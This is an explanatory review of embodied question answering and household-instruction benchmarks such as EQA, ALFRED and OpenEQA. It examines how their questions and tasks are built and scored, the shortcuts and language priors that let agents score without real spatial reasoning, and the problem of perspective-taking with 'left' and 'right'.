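# Embodied question answering benchmarks and what they test of spatial reasoning and perspective-taking

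## What embodied benchmarks ask an agent to do

In embodied question answering, an AI program enters an unfamiliar building, usually a simulated one, looks around through a camera and answers a question about the place. The program is an embodied agent, meaning that it perceives a space from inside it and can move or act there. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta et al., 2017) introduced the task along with EQA, a set of about 5,000 questions. In EQA, the agent receives a written question and its own camera images, and it returns a series of movements followed by a short answer, such as "orange" to the question "What color is the car?"

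Embodied Question Answering (EQA) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different teams can compare their agents. Related benchmarks give the agent a household instruction instead of a question.

### One episode, step by step

An episode is one run of a benchmark, with a scene, a starting position, and a question or instruction. In EQA, the simulator puts the agent at a random spot in a house of about eight rooms and gives it a question as text. The agent's body is a cylinder one metre high that cannot pass through walls or furniture, and its only sense is a single colour camera. At each step it can move forward up to 25 centimetres, turn 9 degrees left or right, or stop. Turning to look behind takes twenty actions, so with a limit of a hundred the agent cannot wander much.

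An agent asked about the car may start in a bedroom, with no car in view. A person would reason that cars are usually in garages and look for a door leading out, and a successful agent has to learn something equivalent. Once the agent stops or runs out of actions, its answering module uses the last few camera images to rank 172 possible answers, all of them colours, rooms or objects.

Most evaluations clear the agent's internal state after each question. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) criticises this practice because a robot in continuous use would waste a great deal of effort if it explored the same home again for every question. An advantage of resetting during a test is that one lucky or unlucky exploration cannot affect the answers to later questions.

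Later benchmarks use longer episodes. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) send the agent to a target object and then ask about things along the way. For example, a household robot might pass a kettle on its way to the sink and later be asked which room the kettle was in. To answer from experience, the agent must have seen the kettle, stored that observation and retrieved it when asked.

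Embodied question answering differs from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph and sees nothing else. An embodied agent chooses its own views. This can hurt, because most random routes through a house lead nowhere useful, but it can also help, because the agent can walk around an obstruction. Das and colleagues found a hint of this benefit. Several of their agents ranked the correct answer higher than the same kind of answering module did when it received the images along the shortest path to the object. Their explanation is that the shortest path ends at the object but not necessarily at a good place to view it.

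The agent's camera gives it an egocentric view, meaning one from its own position and heading. The agent has no floor plan, object list or coordinates. It sees only part of the scene at any moment, which researchers call partial observability, and must move, remember or infer to get the rest.

### Answering questions and following instructions

*ALFRED* (Shridhar et al., 2019) is the instruction-following counterpart of EQA. It gives the agent a goal in everyday English ("Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker"), step-by-step instructions and the camera view. At each time step, the agent returns one of 13 actions and, if the action involves an object, a mask that marks the object's pixels in the image.

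ALFRED tasks require an agent to change a room, and the score depends on the final state of the scene, such as whether the potato is hot and on the counter. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as slicing the only apple when the task is to put a clean apple in the refrigerator. The demonstrations average 50 steps. A planning program produced them with full knowledge of where everything was, while the agent has only its camera. A demonstration therefore shows that the task is possible, but not that an agent could find the knife by looking for it.

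*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,636 questions written by people who watched a recorded tour of a real place and imagined what a user might ask there. In the episodic-memory setting, the agent receives a question and the recorded tour. In the active setting, which reuses 557 of the questions, it receives a question and a starting position from which it must explore. In both settings the agent answers in its own words, and a language model compares the answer with a human one.

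The two settings correspond to two products. In Meta's 2024 announcement of *OpenEQA*, someone asks smart glasses where an office badge is and asks a home robot whether there is any fruit left. The glasses have to rely on what their wearer walked past, while the robot can go and check.

The categories of embodied benchmarks overlap. *Vision-Language Navigation* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) classes both EQA and ALFRED as "goal-oriented" tasks, in which the wording names a goal and the agent chooses the route. That description fits ALFRED's one-line goals better than the step-by-step instructions that come with them, one of which tells the agent to walk to the coffee maker on the right. Questions and instructions also overlap. *Extending Embodied Question Answering from Perception to Decision* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays ALFRED tasks and turns the logs into questions, as one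 of many sources for a set of over four million. Much of that set comes from photographs, first-person video and recordings of robot arms, and asks what a robot should do next. In such items the model answers about images that somebody else chose, as in visual question answering, so a benchmark with "embodied" in its title may not require an agent to move.

### Simulators, scans, and houses the agent has met before

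A simulator is a program that stores a building, draws the camera's view from any position and carries out the agent's actions. EQA uses House3D, which lets an agent move through the more than 45,000 scenes of the SUNCG collection, which people designed with an online interior-design tool. ALFRED uses AI2-THOR, which has objects that an agent can pick up, open, heat or slice. Garg and colleagues also use AI2-THOR, but with program-generated houses.

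Other collections are scans of real buildings. Matterport3D has 90 buildings and Gibson has 572, and the Habitat simulator can load both. OpenEQA uses HM3D, another collection of scanned buildings, and ScanNet, a set of recordings people made by carrying a depth-sensing camera through rooms.

Scans have the clutter and odd corners of places where people live, which designed houses tend to lack, but they are hard to act in. When Shridhar and colleagues compared existing datasets, none of those built on photographs of real places had movable objects or objects that could change state. Majumdar and colleagues limit their active questions to ones the agent can answer just by walking around, so it never has to open a drawer.

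A benchmark's designers must also decide whether to test the agent in places where it has trained. In a seen scene, meaning one that appeared in training, an agent can do well by memorising where the microwave is. None of EQA's 57 test houses are among its 643 training houses. ALFRED reports results for seen and unseen scenes separately, with 1,533 test instructions in 107 seen scenes and 1,529 in 8 unseen ones. Each ALFRED scene is a single room, so the unseen score is based on eight rooms, a narrow base for general claims about new homes.

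The distinction is harder to apply to OpenEQA, where the tested models had no further training for the task. Whether a scene is new to such a model depends on what its developer trained it on, which outsiders often cannot find out.

### Right answers without looking

Almost anyone can answer "What room is the fridge in?" about a house they have never visited, so it is a poor test question. A question's language prior is the answer its wording makes likely before anyone has looked, which here is "kitchen". Questions about photographs have the same weakness. In one well-known early collection, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

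If nearly every fridge in a benchmark is in a kitchen, an agent can use the language prior to answer "What room is the fridge in?" without the skill the question is meant to test. Such a regularity in the benchmark is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead applies the term to a model's decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, including real use. An agent that always places the fridge in the kitchen gets full marks until it meets a house with the fridge in the garage, where someone might need to ask. Das and colleagues saw the problem and had their question generator discard this question.

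Shortcuts can also exist outside the wording of the questions. One group of questions in the benchmark by Garg and colleagues asks how many rooms the route passed through. In the conditions where the model receives hand-picked images, the number of images often equals the number of rooms, so a model could answer correctly by counting the images without using what they show.

Researchers usually check for language priors with a blind baseline, the score of a model that receives the question but no images. Majumdar and colleagues include one to show how well a model can do with only prior knowledge and guessing. The vision gain is the same model's score with images minus its blind score on the same questions.

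*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) showed that simple question-only models beat, or came close to, the EQA methods then available, all of which used camera images. Eight years later, Garg and colleagues tested a small vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and produces text) on 200 episodes with 800 multiple-choice questions. It never reached its target but still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. Without any images it scored 45.4%, and random guessing would have scored about 33%. Its score rose to 57.4% when it was given images from the reference route, so the route did hold useful evidence that the agent had failed to collect.

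The blind condition was generous because the text also named the room where the target stood. A larger model might well explore better, but a reader who saw only the 45.5% figure would have had no reason to suspect that the agent typically travelled about a metre before it got stuck.

### Whose left, and whose right

When two people face each other across a table, a mug on one person's right is on the other's left. Both descriptions are correct because each person uses a different frame of reference, the origin and axes that define directions such as "left", "behind" or "north".

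Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, describe a scene with a ball, a car and a woman looking on. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right from the car's own viewpoint, which is set by its front and back. When nobody specifies a viewpoint, English speakers tend to use the camera's, which matches their own view of the scene. Speakers of other languages follow other conventions. Compass directions avoid the ambiguity, but people rarely use them to locate household objects.

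Perspective-taking is working out what is visible, or where things lie, from a position and heading that are not one's own. In the mug example, swapping left and right gives the correct result only because the two people face each other. For a third person at the end of the table nearest the mug, the mug is more or less straight ahead, and working that out requires mentally rotating the scene by a quarter turn. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that some recent models behave as if they only swapped left and right, and fail when the other person's heading differs by an angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

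Left and right depend on an embodied agent's viewpoint even when it is alone. If it enters a kitchen with the sink on its left, the sink is on its right when it walks out. Questions that use these terms therefore need a frame of reference, but not all of them specify one. One question in OpenEQA is "What is left of the kitchen pass through?", and the accepted answer is a bicycle. That is correct only from one side of the opening, presumably the side shown in the video tour. From the other side, the bicycle would be to the right. Another item is much clearer because it places the speaker on the living room couch, watching TV, and asks which room is directly behind them. The couch and the television fix the speaker's position and heading, and the agent has to reason from a position it does not occupy.

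Suppose someone sits facing a home robot and asks for "the cup on my left", which is on the robot's right. If the robot interprets "left" from its own camera's viewpoint and there is a cup on that side too, it will fetch the wrong cup, and its view will contain no sign of the mistake. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which vision-language models mostly used the camera's frame of reference when the prompt stated none.

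People often give such instructions without saying whose left they mean. Li, Scalise and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial References and Perspective in Natural Language Instructions for Collaborative Manipulation*, asked online participants to tell a partner across a table, described as either a human or a robot, which block to pick up. Of 1,400 instructions, 58% depended on a perspective, and more than half of those did not say whose. Other participants then tried to find the block from the instructions. They chose correctly 80% of the time when the instruction needed no perspective and 62% when it needed one but did not state it. Stating the partner's perspective raised accuracy only to 66%. These participants saw the table from the writer's side, so they still had to picture it from the other side to follow an instruction phrased for the partner.

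*HEIR* (2026) describes trials in which robots made related errors. When a participant asked for the bottle of water on the desk, a robot without access to the person's view went to the bottle on a nearer coffee table. Asked to "bring me that thing", a robot that could not tell where the person was looking grasped the wrong object. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, needs more reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

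## Generating questions from templates: EQA and its successors

Das and colleagues generated EQA's questions from templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for an object or a room. A program fills the gaps using the labels that come with each SUNCG house, which list its rooms and the objects in them. It also works out the answers from these labels, so nobody has to look at the house. This makes thousands of questions easy to produce and lets the designers control how often each kind of question and each answer occurs.

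### From labels to a question

Each EQA question starts as a short chain of operations. For questions about where something is, the chain is:

select(objects) → unique(objects) → query(location)

Take a house with one piano, one bathtub and two televisions. The first step, select, returns every object in the house. The second, unique, keeps only the objects that occur once, so the piano and the bathtub stay and the televisions go. The third, query, writes a question for each remaining object and looks up the answer. One result is "What room is the piano located in?", with the answer "living room". Without the second step, the house would also produce a question about "the television", which could have two right answers. (The final version of the paper renames this step "singleton".)

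Questions about the colour, position or relative distance of objects in a named room go through the uniqueness step twice, first for the room and then for the objects. Questions about whether a room contains something, or how many it contains, need only the room to be unique. A house with two bathrooms therefore produces no question about the bathtub "in the bathroom", even if it has only one bathtub. For questions about position, an extra step called relate finds pairs of objects in which one is on, above, below or next to the other.

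Some problems needed manual rules. Das and colleagues listed objects that the program should never ask about because they were too small (a switch), too vague ("decoration") or transparent (a glass). They merged labels for things that look alike, such as teapots and coffee kettles. They also used only houses with 300 to 800 square metres of floor space and at least one kitchen, living room, dining room and bedroom. Similar generators will need such rules because a question that is unambiguous according to the labels can still be impossible to answer through a camera.

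### Nine question types, four of them used

Das and colleagues defined nine types of question. Version 1 of the dataset, the one that researchers have used, contains four.

| Type | Example | Answer | In version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| location | What room is the piano located in? | a room | yes |
| color | What color is the piano? | a colour | yes |
| color_room | What color is the piano in the living room? | a colour | yes |
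| preposition | What is next to the piano in the living room? | an object | yes |
| existence | Is there a piano in the living room? | yes or no | no |
| logical | Is there a piano and a sofa in the living room? | yes or no | no |
| count | How many sofas in the living room? | a number | no |
| room_count | How many bedrooms in the house? | a number | no |
| distance | Is the sofa closer to the piano than to the television? | yes or no | no |

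Each of the four chosen types concerns a single target object, so the shortest path to that object can be used as a demonstration to train an agent. A question about the number of bedrooms has no such path, because the agent may have to see the whole house. The other five types remain only as code for generating questions, which the project labels "v1-extended", according to Ecosyste.ms' *EmbodiedQA*, a copy of the code's documentation.

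The unused question types also have safeguards. Distance questions require the two distances to differ by at least two metres, so that the answer is visually clear. Counting questions stop at about five objects, because counting more is tedious for people. The generator also adds existence questions whose answer is "no", such as asking about a piano in a living room that has none, provided that living rooms in other houses do have pianos. The labels list only objects that are present, so without these questions every answer would be "yes".

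None of the nine question types requires the agent to choose a frame of reference. The templates do not contain "left", "right", "in front of" or "behind". They use relations that hold wherever the agent stands or faces, such as a cup being on a table or a sofa being nearer to the piano than to the television. An agent could answer all nine types perfectly and still be unable to work out what is to the left of a person sitting on the sofa.

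### What the entropy filter lets through

Templates produce obvious questions as readily as good ones. To remove the obvious ones, Das and colleagues took each question, collected its answers from all the houses where it applies, and dropped it if the answers were too alike. Their measure is normalized entropy. Entropy is zero when every house gives the same answer, and it rises as the answers spread more evenly. Normalizing divides it by its highest possible value, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. If a question has k different answers, with shares p₁ to pₖ, the usual formula is:

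normalized entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

A question stays if it scores at least 0.5 and applies to at least four houses. With fewer houses, the estimate is unreliable.

Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a formula for the normalization, so the division by log k is an assumption. Dividing by the logarithm of 172, the total number of possible answers, cannot be right. Even a location question with answers spread evenly over all 12 rooms that EQA covers would then score only 0.48, and version 1 would contain no location questions. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of answers available to that type of question, such as 12 for rooms, fits the text and would be much stricter than dividing by log k. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar filter to yes/no questions and states that its maximum is 1, which is consistent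 with both of these divisors.

The filter is lenient under the usual formula. Suppose that the bathtub is grey in 50% of houses, white in 30% and brown in 20%. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485. The maximum for three answers is 1.585, so the question scores 0.94 and passes easily, even though an agent that always answers "grey" is right half the time.

Questions with only two answers can be far more lopsided. Suppose nine houses each have one piano, in the living room in eight of them and in a bedroom in the ninth. The location question scores just over 0.50 and stays in the dataset, although "living room" is correct 89% of the time. If a tenth house also had its piano in the living room, the score would fall to 0.47 and the question would be removed.

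The filter is lenient because entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread, not how often a guess succeeds. A question with two equally common answers scores 1.0, and so does one with ten, but a guesser is right half the time with two answers and a tenth of the time with ten. Designers who want to limit guessing can instead cap the share of the most common answer.

Repeated questions also make guessing easier. EQA's 4,246 training questions use only 147 different wordings, so each wording appears in about 29 houses on average. The test houses are new to the agent, but *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* reports that in a later release of the dataset, all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appear in training. In that paper, a model that always gave each question's most common training answer was right 48% of the time.

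### How little spatial content was left

The filter removed most of the spatial questions. Preposition questions make up only 2.9% of version 1, or about 150 questions, because many common spatial relations are predictable enough to answer without exploring. If the test set has the same share, about 15 of its 529 questions are about prepositions, and an agent that got them all wrong would lose about three percentage points.

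Well over half of the remaining questions ask for a colour, and the rest ask which room something is in. A good score on version 1 would therefore be evidence that an agent can find an object and recognise its colour or the room around it. It would be very weak evidence that the agent knows how objects are arranged, even though Das and colleagues list spatial reasoning among the abilities their question types test.

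### Agents that ended farther from the target

Das and colleagues scored navigation separately from answers. They started each agent 10, 30 or 50 actions from the target object and measured how far away it was when it stopped. These starting points were only about 0.6, 1.6 and 2.8 metres from the target, so the test covered the last part of a search through a house.

"Embodied Question Answering" compared its agent with four simpler baselines. Two chose each move from the last five images, and two had a memory of the episode. One of each pair also received the question. All four ended farther from the target than they began, from every starting distance. In the worst case, the agent with neither memory nor the question started about 0.65 metres away and ended 2.09 metres away. It had no stop action, so it kept moving until it reached the limit of 100 actions.

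The main agent, trained to imitate shortest paths, ended 12 to 16 centimetres nearer the target than it started. Further training that rewarded correct answers and getting closer made it explore more. It entered the target's room more often but tended to overshoot, and from the two nearer starting points it ended farther from the target than it began. On a subset of the test questions, people who steered the agent by remote control finished in the right room 86% of the time.

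These differences in navigation had almost no effect on the answers. The average rank of the correct answer in the agent's list, where 1 is perfect, stayed between about 3.0 and 3.6 for every agent, and was 3.2 when the answering module received images from the shortest path. An agent that finished two metres from the object answered about as well as one that finished half a metre away, which suggests that the images contributed little.

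### Two releases, and houses that are gone

The paper describes 5,281 questions in version 1, but the release that *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* used has 8,985, divided into 7,190 for training, 862 for validation and 933 for testing. The larger set came with the public code in June 2018. It also gave colour answers as names instead of codes, which may be why the number of possible answers fell from 172 to 72.

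A later update replaced the shortest paths because the original method for computing them was sometimes inaccurate. With the new paths, the baseline with memory ended on average 8.11 metres from the target after starting 50 actions away, according to Ecosyste.ms. In the paper, no agent's average was above 3.14 metres. Results from the two releases are therefore not comparable, and "EQA v1" in a table of results can refer to either.

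Running EQA version 1 requires the SUNCG houses, which are no longer available for download. The questions are in a separate file, so a team without an old copy of the houses can test only models that take no images.

### The same templates in scanned homes

Wijmans, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception*, moved the task to Matterport3D's scans of real homes. Their program produced 1,136 questions for 83 of the 90 homes, and the other seven had none left after filtering. They kept the location, color and color_room question types but dropped the preposition type because it had few questions and strongly biased answers. The scans had no colour labels, so crowdworkers chose each object's main colour from a palette of 24.

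This version is harder than the original in some ways. The test homes can contain objects unlike any in the training homes, whereas the original test houses contained only familiar objects in new arrangements. Only the combination of object and room in a question has to be unique, so naming the room tells the agent less about where to go. Images still improved the answers only a little. With images from the correct route, the best model answered 46.2% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 38.3% for the best model without images.

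Wijmans and colleagues also found a flaw in the navigation test they took from EQA. To start an agent 30 actions from the target, the test walks it along the shortest path until 30 actions remain, so the agent usually faces the right way when it takes control. An agent that only moves forward then does well, because it heads towards the target and eventually gets stuck against an obstacle, which works as a stop. An agent that moves at random also does well, because its left and right turns tend to cancel out and it cannot move backwards. Adding vision tended to increase the final distance from the target, though it gave agents a better view of the object and usually reduced collisions.

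Anyone who reuses this setup should include the forward-only agent as a baseline, because without it a small gain in distance can look like evidence that the tested agent understands the question.

### IQUAD: rearranging the kitchen

EQA's houses are fixed, so its designers could only discard questions whose answers were too predictable. *IQA* (Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) instead rearranges the movable objects for each question in its IQUAD dataset, which uses 30 kitchens in the AI2-THOR simulator. The agent can open and close fridges, cabinets and drawers, and often has to do so to find the answer.

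IQUAD has over 75,000 multiple-choice questions, divided equally among three types:

- Existence questions ask whether an object is in the room.
- Counting questions ask how many there are, with answers from 0 to 3, according to *Shifting the Baseline* (2018).
- Spatial relationship questions ask whether an object is in or on something, such as lettuce in the fridge or a cup on the counter.

Each question appears with arrangements that give it different answers, so always choosing the most common answer scores 50% on the two yes/no types and 25% on counting.

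With the kitchens rearranged, a model cannot rely on a rule such as "apples are always in the fridge". But EQA was meant partly to test knowledge of where people keep things, as in the example of looking for the car in the garage. Whether this knowledge is a shortcut depends on the question. It tells an agent where to look when asked what colour the car is, but it also lets the agent guess which room the car is in without looking.

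Gordon and colleagues' agent correctly answered 68% of existence questions, 30% of counting questions and 59% of spatial questions in kitchens it had not trained in. In a small sample, people scored 90%, 80% and 90%. With perfect object recognition and navigation, the agent reached 89%, 48% and 73%, which suggests that much of its difficulty with counting had other causes. Counting also requires a thorough search and a record of what the agent has already seen.

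The spatial questions are also limited, because "in" and "on" are relations between two objects and do not depend on the viewer. The agent did not represent the difference between them. It stored its map of the room as a flat plan, where an apple inside the fridge and an apple on top of it are in the same place.

### Comparing things in different places

An EQA agent can answer from its last few images because each question has one target. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* uses questions with multiple targets, such as whether a dresser in the bedroom is bigger than an oven in the kitchen. The agent has to find one object, remember the relevant information while it looks for the other, and then compare them.

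The dataset has 19,287 yes/no questions in 588 of the SUNCG houses, so it depends on the same missing scenes as EQA. Its six types compare:

- the colours of two objects in the same room
- the colours of two objects in different rooms
- the sizes of two objects in the same room
- the sizes of two objects in different rooms
- the distances from one object to two others
- the sizes of two rooms

Before accepting a question, the program checks that the agent can actually reach all the targets.

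Yu and colleagues raised the entropy threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. For a yes/no question, the more common answer can then be right at most 68% of the time, compared with 89% under EQA's threshold. The stricter filter removed many size comparisons, such as whether a bed is bigger than a cup, because everyone knows the answer. The most frequent answer in the test set, "no", is correct for 53% of questions, and models given only the question scored at most about 54%.

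The best agent answered 61% correctly. Its scores fell with distance, from 72% on questions with short routes to 55% on those with long ones. To find out how much of the difficulty was navigation, Yu and colleagues also gave the model the shortest route and the best view of each target. Accuracy rose to 83% overall, but only to 69% on distance comparisons, which are the most spatial of the six question types and had the lowest score. This is probably because the best view of an object centres on it, and three separate close-ups contain little information about the distances between the objects.

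*Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025) brings questions with several targets to scanned buildings.

*Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* describes a dataset, MT-HM3D, with 1,587 questions in 500 HM3D scenes, including comparisons, counts and questions about whether two things are in the same room. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller model wrote the questions, the smaller model removed illogical ones, and people checked the rest. Language models can produce more varied wording than templates, but this makes EQA's filter harder to apply, because it needs the same question in at least four scenes and questions that a model writes for one scene at a time may rarely repeat.

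## Scoring household tasks: ALFRED

ALFRED scores the state in which an agent leaves a room. An agent can't complete a task such as heating a potato by guessing a word, so the guessing that undermines EQA's questions is much less of a problem here. ALFRED has other shortcuts, though, and most of them come from how Shridhar and colleagues built its tasks.

### How a task comes about

Each task starts as a short list of settings: a task type, a room, an object to pick up, a destination and sometimes a second object. One such list is Heat & Place, potato, counter top, kitchen 8. There are seven task types:

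- Pick & Place: move an object, such as a watch, to a coffee table.
- Pick Two & Place: do the same with two objects of one kind.
- Stack & Place: put an object in or on a movable one, such as a spoon in a bowl, and move both.
- Clean & Place: wash an object and put it somewhere.
- Heat & Place: the same with a microwave.
- Cool & Place: the same with a fridge.
- Examine in Light: pick up an object and switch on a lamp.

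The settings draw on 58 types of object, 26 types of receptacle (something that holds objects, such as a table or a drawer) and 120 rooms, with 30 each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. A program chose the combinations to balance the dataset, so if apples had come up more often than plungers, for example, it favoured plungers. This was meant to stop agents from ignoring the instruction and carrying out a common task.

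For each of 2,685 combinations, the program put the agent and the objects in random positions three times, and a planner worked out a demonstration each time, for a total of 8,055. Crowdworkers watched a video of each demonstration, divided into segments, and wrote one instruction for each segment and a one-sentence goal for the whole. At least three workers described each demonstration, for a total of 25,743 descriptions.

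Other workers compared the three descriptions of each demonstration, without seeing the video, and rejected any that did not match. The rejected ones had errors such as "egg" for "potato" or "left" for "right". Because they compared the descriptions only with each other, a wrong "left" could go unnoticed if two of the three descriptions had the same mistake.

Five of the agent's 13 actions move it or turn its camera, seven handle objects, and one ends the episode. When the agent marks an object's pixels, the simulator acts on the object whose outline best overlaps them. Marking an object is harder than naming one from a list because the agent has to locate the object in its view.

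### From the final state to a score

Task success is 1 if every goal condition holds at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise. A goal condition is one fact about the final state of the scene. "Put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four:

1. A potato is in slices.
2. A potato slice is hot.
3. A potato slice is on a counter top.
4. The hot slice and the slice on the counter top are the same one.

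Goal-condition success is the share of these conditions that hold. An agent that slices the potato and carries a cold slice to the counter meets conditions 1 and 3, so it scores 50%. An agent that heats one slice but puts a different one on the counter misses only the fourth condition and scores 75%. ALFRED tasks have 2.55 goal conditions on average, so partial credit comes in large steps.

Both scores also have a path-weighted version:

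path-weighted score = score × L* / max(L*, L)

Here L* is the number of actions in the demonstration and L is the number the agent took. If the demonstration took 50 actions and the agent took 100, the factor is 50/100, and a successful episode counts as 0.5 instead of 1. With the same factor, the score for the agent with the cold potato slice would drop from 50% to 25%. An agent that finishes in 40 actions gets no bonus, because the factor cannot exceed 1. Turns and camera tilts count as actions, so the factor measures effort, not just distance.

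The demonstrations contain no searching, so an agent that opens three cabinets before it finds the mug loses points. Skill could not have prevented this loss unless the instructions identified the right cabinet. People lost few points this way. Five participants each attempted 20 tasks in unseen rooms, using a keyboard and mouse, and succeeded at 91.0% of them, or 85.8% with path weighting. With only 100 tasks, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

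The simulator also ends an episode after 1,000 actions, or after more than ten failed ones, such as walking into a wall or trying to pick up a countertop.

### The first results

Shridhar and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the demonstrations. The best network completed 4.0% of the test tasks in seen rooms and 0.5% in unseen ones. When the researchers removed the images, the model completed 0.0% of the tasks in seen rooms and 0.2% in unseen rooms. When they removed the language instead, it completed 0.2% in both.

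The ALFRED paper concluded that an agent needs both vision and language for these tasks. The results in seen rooms support this, since the full model completed about 61 tasks (4.0%) and the models with an input removed completed three at most. The evidence from unseen rooms is much weaker. The full model completed only about eight of the 1,529 tasks there, compared with about three for the reduced models, so removing an input could not reveal much.

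Goal-condition success has the same problem. In unseen rooms, the full models met about 7% of the goal conditions, and the models without images or without language met 6.6%. A model without images could still follow the written directions, and it had memorised where common objects such as microwaves appear on the screen, usually near the middle. A new agent that scores around 7% may therefore have learned nothing about the rooms or the instructions.

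To find out which steps were hard, Shridhar and colleagues divided the tasks into sub-goals, such as going to the potato or heating it. A task has 7.5 of these on average. For each test, the simulator forced the agent through the demonstration up to the start of one sub-goal and then let the agent take over. These path-weighted success rates are from the validation set, a separate set of tasks for developing agents:

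| Sub-goal | Seen rooms, no language | Seen rooms, full input | Unseen rooms, no language | Unseen rooms, full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a place | 28% | 49% | 17% | 21% |
| Pick up | 22% | 32% | 9% | 20% |
| Heat | 87% | 85% | 86% | 88% |
| Average of all eight types | 59% | 67% | 30% | 45% |

The heating sub-goal succeeds almost regardless of the object or the instruction. The agent starts at the microwave, and microwaves look much alike across kitchens, so one memorised routine is enough. Getting to the right place is the most spatial sub-goal, and instructions added 21 points to its score in seen rooms but only four in unseen ones. The model without images scored below 2% on every type of sub-goal, which is stronger evidence that vision matters than the whole-task results are.

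The sub-goal scores also help explain why whole tasks failed so often. If each sub-goal succeeded independently 67% of the time, an agent would complete a chain of 7.5 sub-goals about 5% of the time, and at 45% about 0.3% of the time. The same model's actual success rates on the validation tasks were lower, at 2.4% and 0.1%. A low success rate on ALFRED can therefore come from moderate weaknesses in many skills, and readers can't tell from the rate alone which ones.

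### From 0.4% to about 60%

Van-Quang Nguyen and Takayuki Okatani of Tohoku University won the first ALFRED challenge, raising the success rate in unseen rooms from the baseline's 0.4% to 4.5%, according to the challenge page. Most of the later progress came from systems that build a map of the room.

*ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results that illustrate the difference. E.T., a network that turns images and words directly into actions, completed 38.4% of tasks in seen rooms but only 8.6% in unseen ones. FILM, which maps what it sees and plans routes on that map, completed 27.7% in seen rooms and 26.5% in unseen ones. E.T. had apparently learned a good deal about particular rooms, which would have looked like skill on a benchmark without unseen rooms.

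In *RePlan-Bot*, Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that revises its plan while it works. It completed 47.6% of the unseen test tasks with the step-by-step instructions and 44.8% with only the one-line goal. They call this state of the art, but their comparison omits DISCO, ThinkBot and ESCAPE, which scored higher. The success rates below are for unseen test rooms, with path-weighted scores in brackets. RePlan-Bot's figures come from its own paper and the rest from the ESCAPE paper.

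| System | With step-by-step instructions | With the goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| FILM | 26.5% (10.6%) | 24.5% (9.7%) |
| Prompter | 45.3% (20.8%) | 41.5% (18.8%) |
| CAPEAM | 46.1% (19.5%) | 43.7% (17.6%) |
| RePlan-Bot | 47.6% (21.9%) | 44.8% (21.9%) |
| DISCO | 56.5% (36.5%) | 54.7% (35.5%) |
| ThinkBot | 57.8% (26.9%) | not listed |
| ESCAPE | 60.8% (46.8%) | 56.0% (41.8%) |

ThinkBot completed slightly more tasks than DISCO, but its path-weighted score is almost ten points lower because it took longer routes.

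Tables like this one also need checking against the original papers. RePlan-Bot has the same path-weighted score, 21.89%, with and without the step-by-step instructions, which may be a copying error. The RePlan-Bot paper gives 43.2% for CAPEAM with full instructions instead of 46.1%, because Gong and colleagues reran that system.

ESCAPE has the highest score in the table, but it may not hold the record. Teams can submit results to the official leaderboard without explaining their method, and later papers such as *GraphThink* (August 2026) also use the test set. The best system therefore completes at least 60.8% of tasks in unseen rooms. That figure is about 30 points below the human score.

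The ALFRED leaderboard's rules make its scores easier to compare. According to the leaderboard page, an agent may use only colour images and the written instructions at test time. Developers may use the simulator's depth measurements, object outlines and other internal data only in training.

### Filling in a template

Because every task comes from a few settings, a planner can do well by recovering those settings from the instruction. Take "Put a hot potato slice on the counter". The planner classifies this as Heat & Place, with a potato slice as the object and a counter top as the destination. It then fills in a fixed sequence:

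find a knife → pick it up → find a potato → slice it → put the knife down → pick up a slice → find the microwave → heat the slice → find a counter top → put the slice there

Several systems in the table plan this way. According to *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026), FILM and Prompter depend on hand-designed action sequences for particular task types. Gong and colleagues describe CAPEAM as matching objects to predefined templates. ESCAPE reuses FILM's instruction-processing module.

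ALFRED is meant to test whether an agent understands instructions, but templates reduce this to choosing one of seven task categories and naming two or three objects. Templates are sensible for a robot that only does those seven kinds of task, though they don't cover an instruction to put the mug beside the sink or to turn the chair to face the window.

They can also fail when a room is not arranged as the template assumes. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the template includes a step for picking up a sponge inside a closed cabinet but none for opening the door. RePlan-Bot uses a language model to check the plan against what the agent has seen and add the missing step. Without this check, its success rate in unseen rooms fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. The check also corrects other mistakes, such as looking for a cup when the room has only a mug, so missing steps account for only part of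 this drop. Most of the tasks the system can complete seem to fit the templates well enough.

AtomTree uses no templates and no training on ALFRED. A general-purpose language model decides at each point whether to divide the current goal into smaller ones or to act. Given only the one-line goal, AtomTree completed 41.2% of the test tasks in unseen rooms, nearly as many as Prompter.

Its language model receives very little spatial information, and no positions or distances. It gets the current goal, the name of the object in the agent's hand, the names of objects in view and of those seen earlier, and a list of past actions and whether they worked. A separate program keeps a map and computes the shortest route to whatever the language model names.

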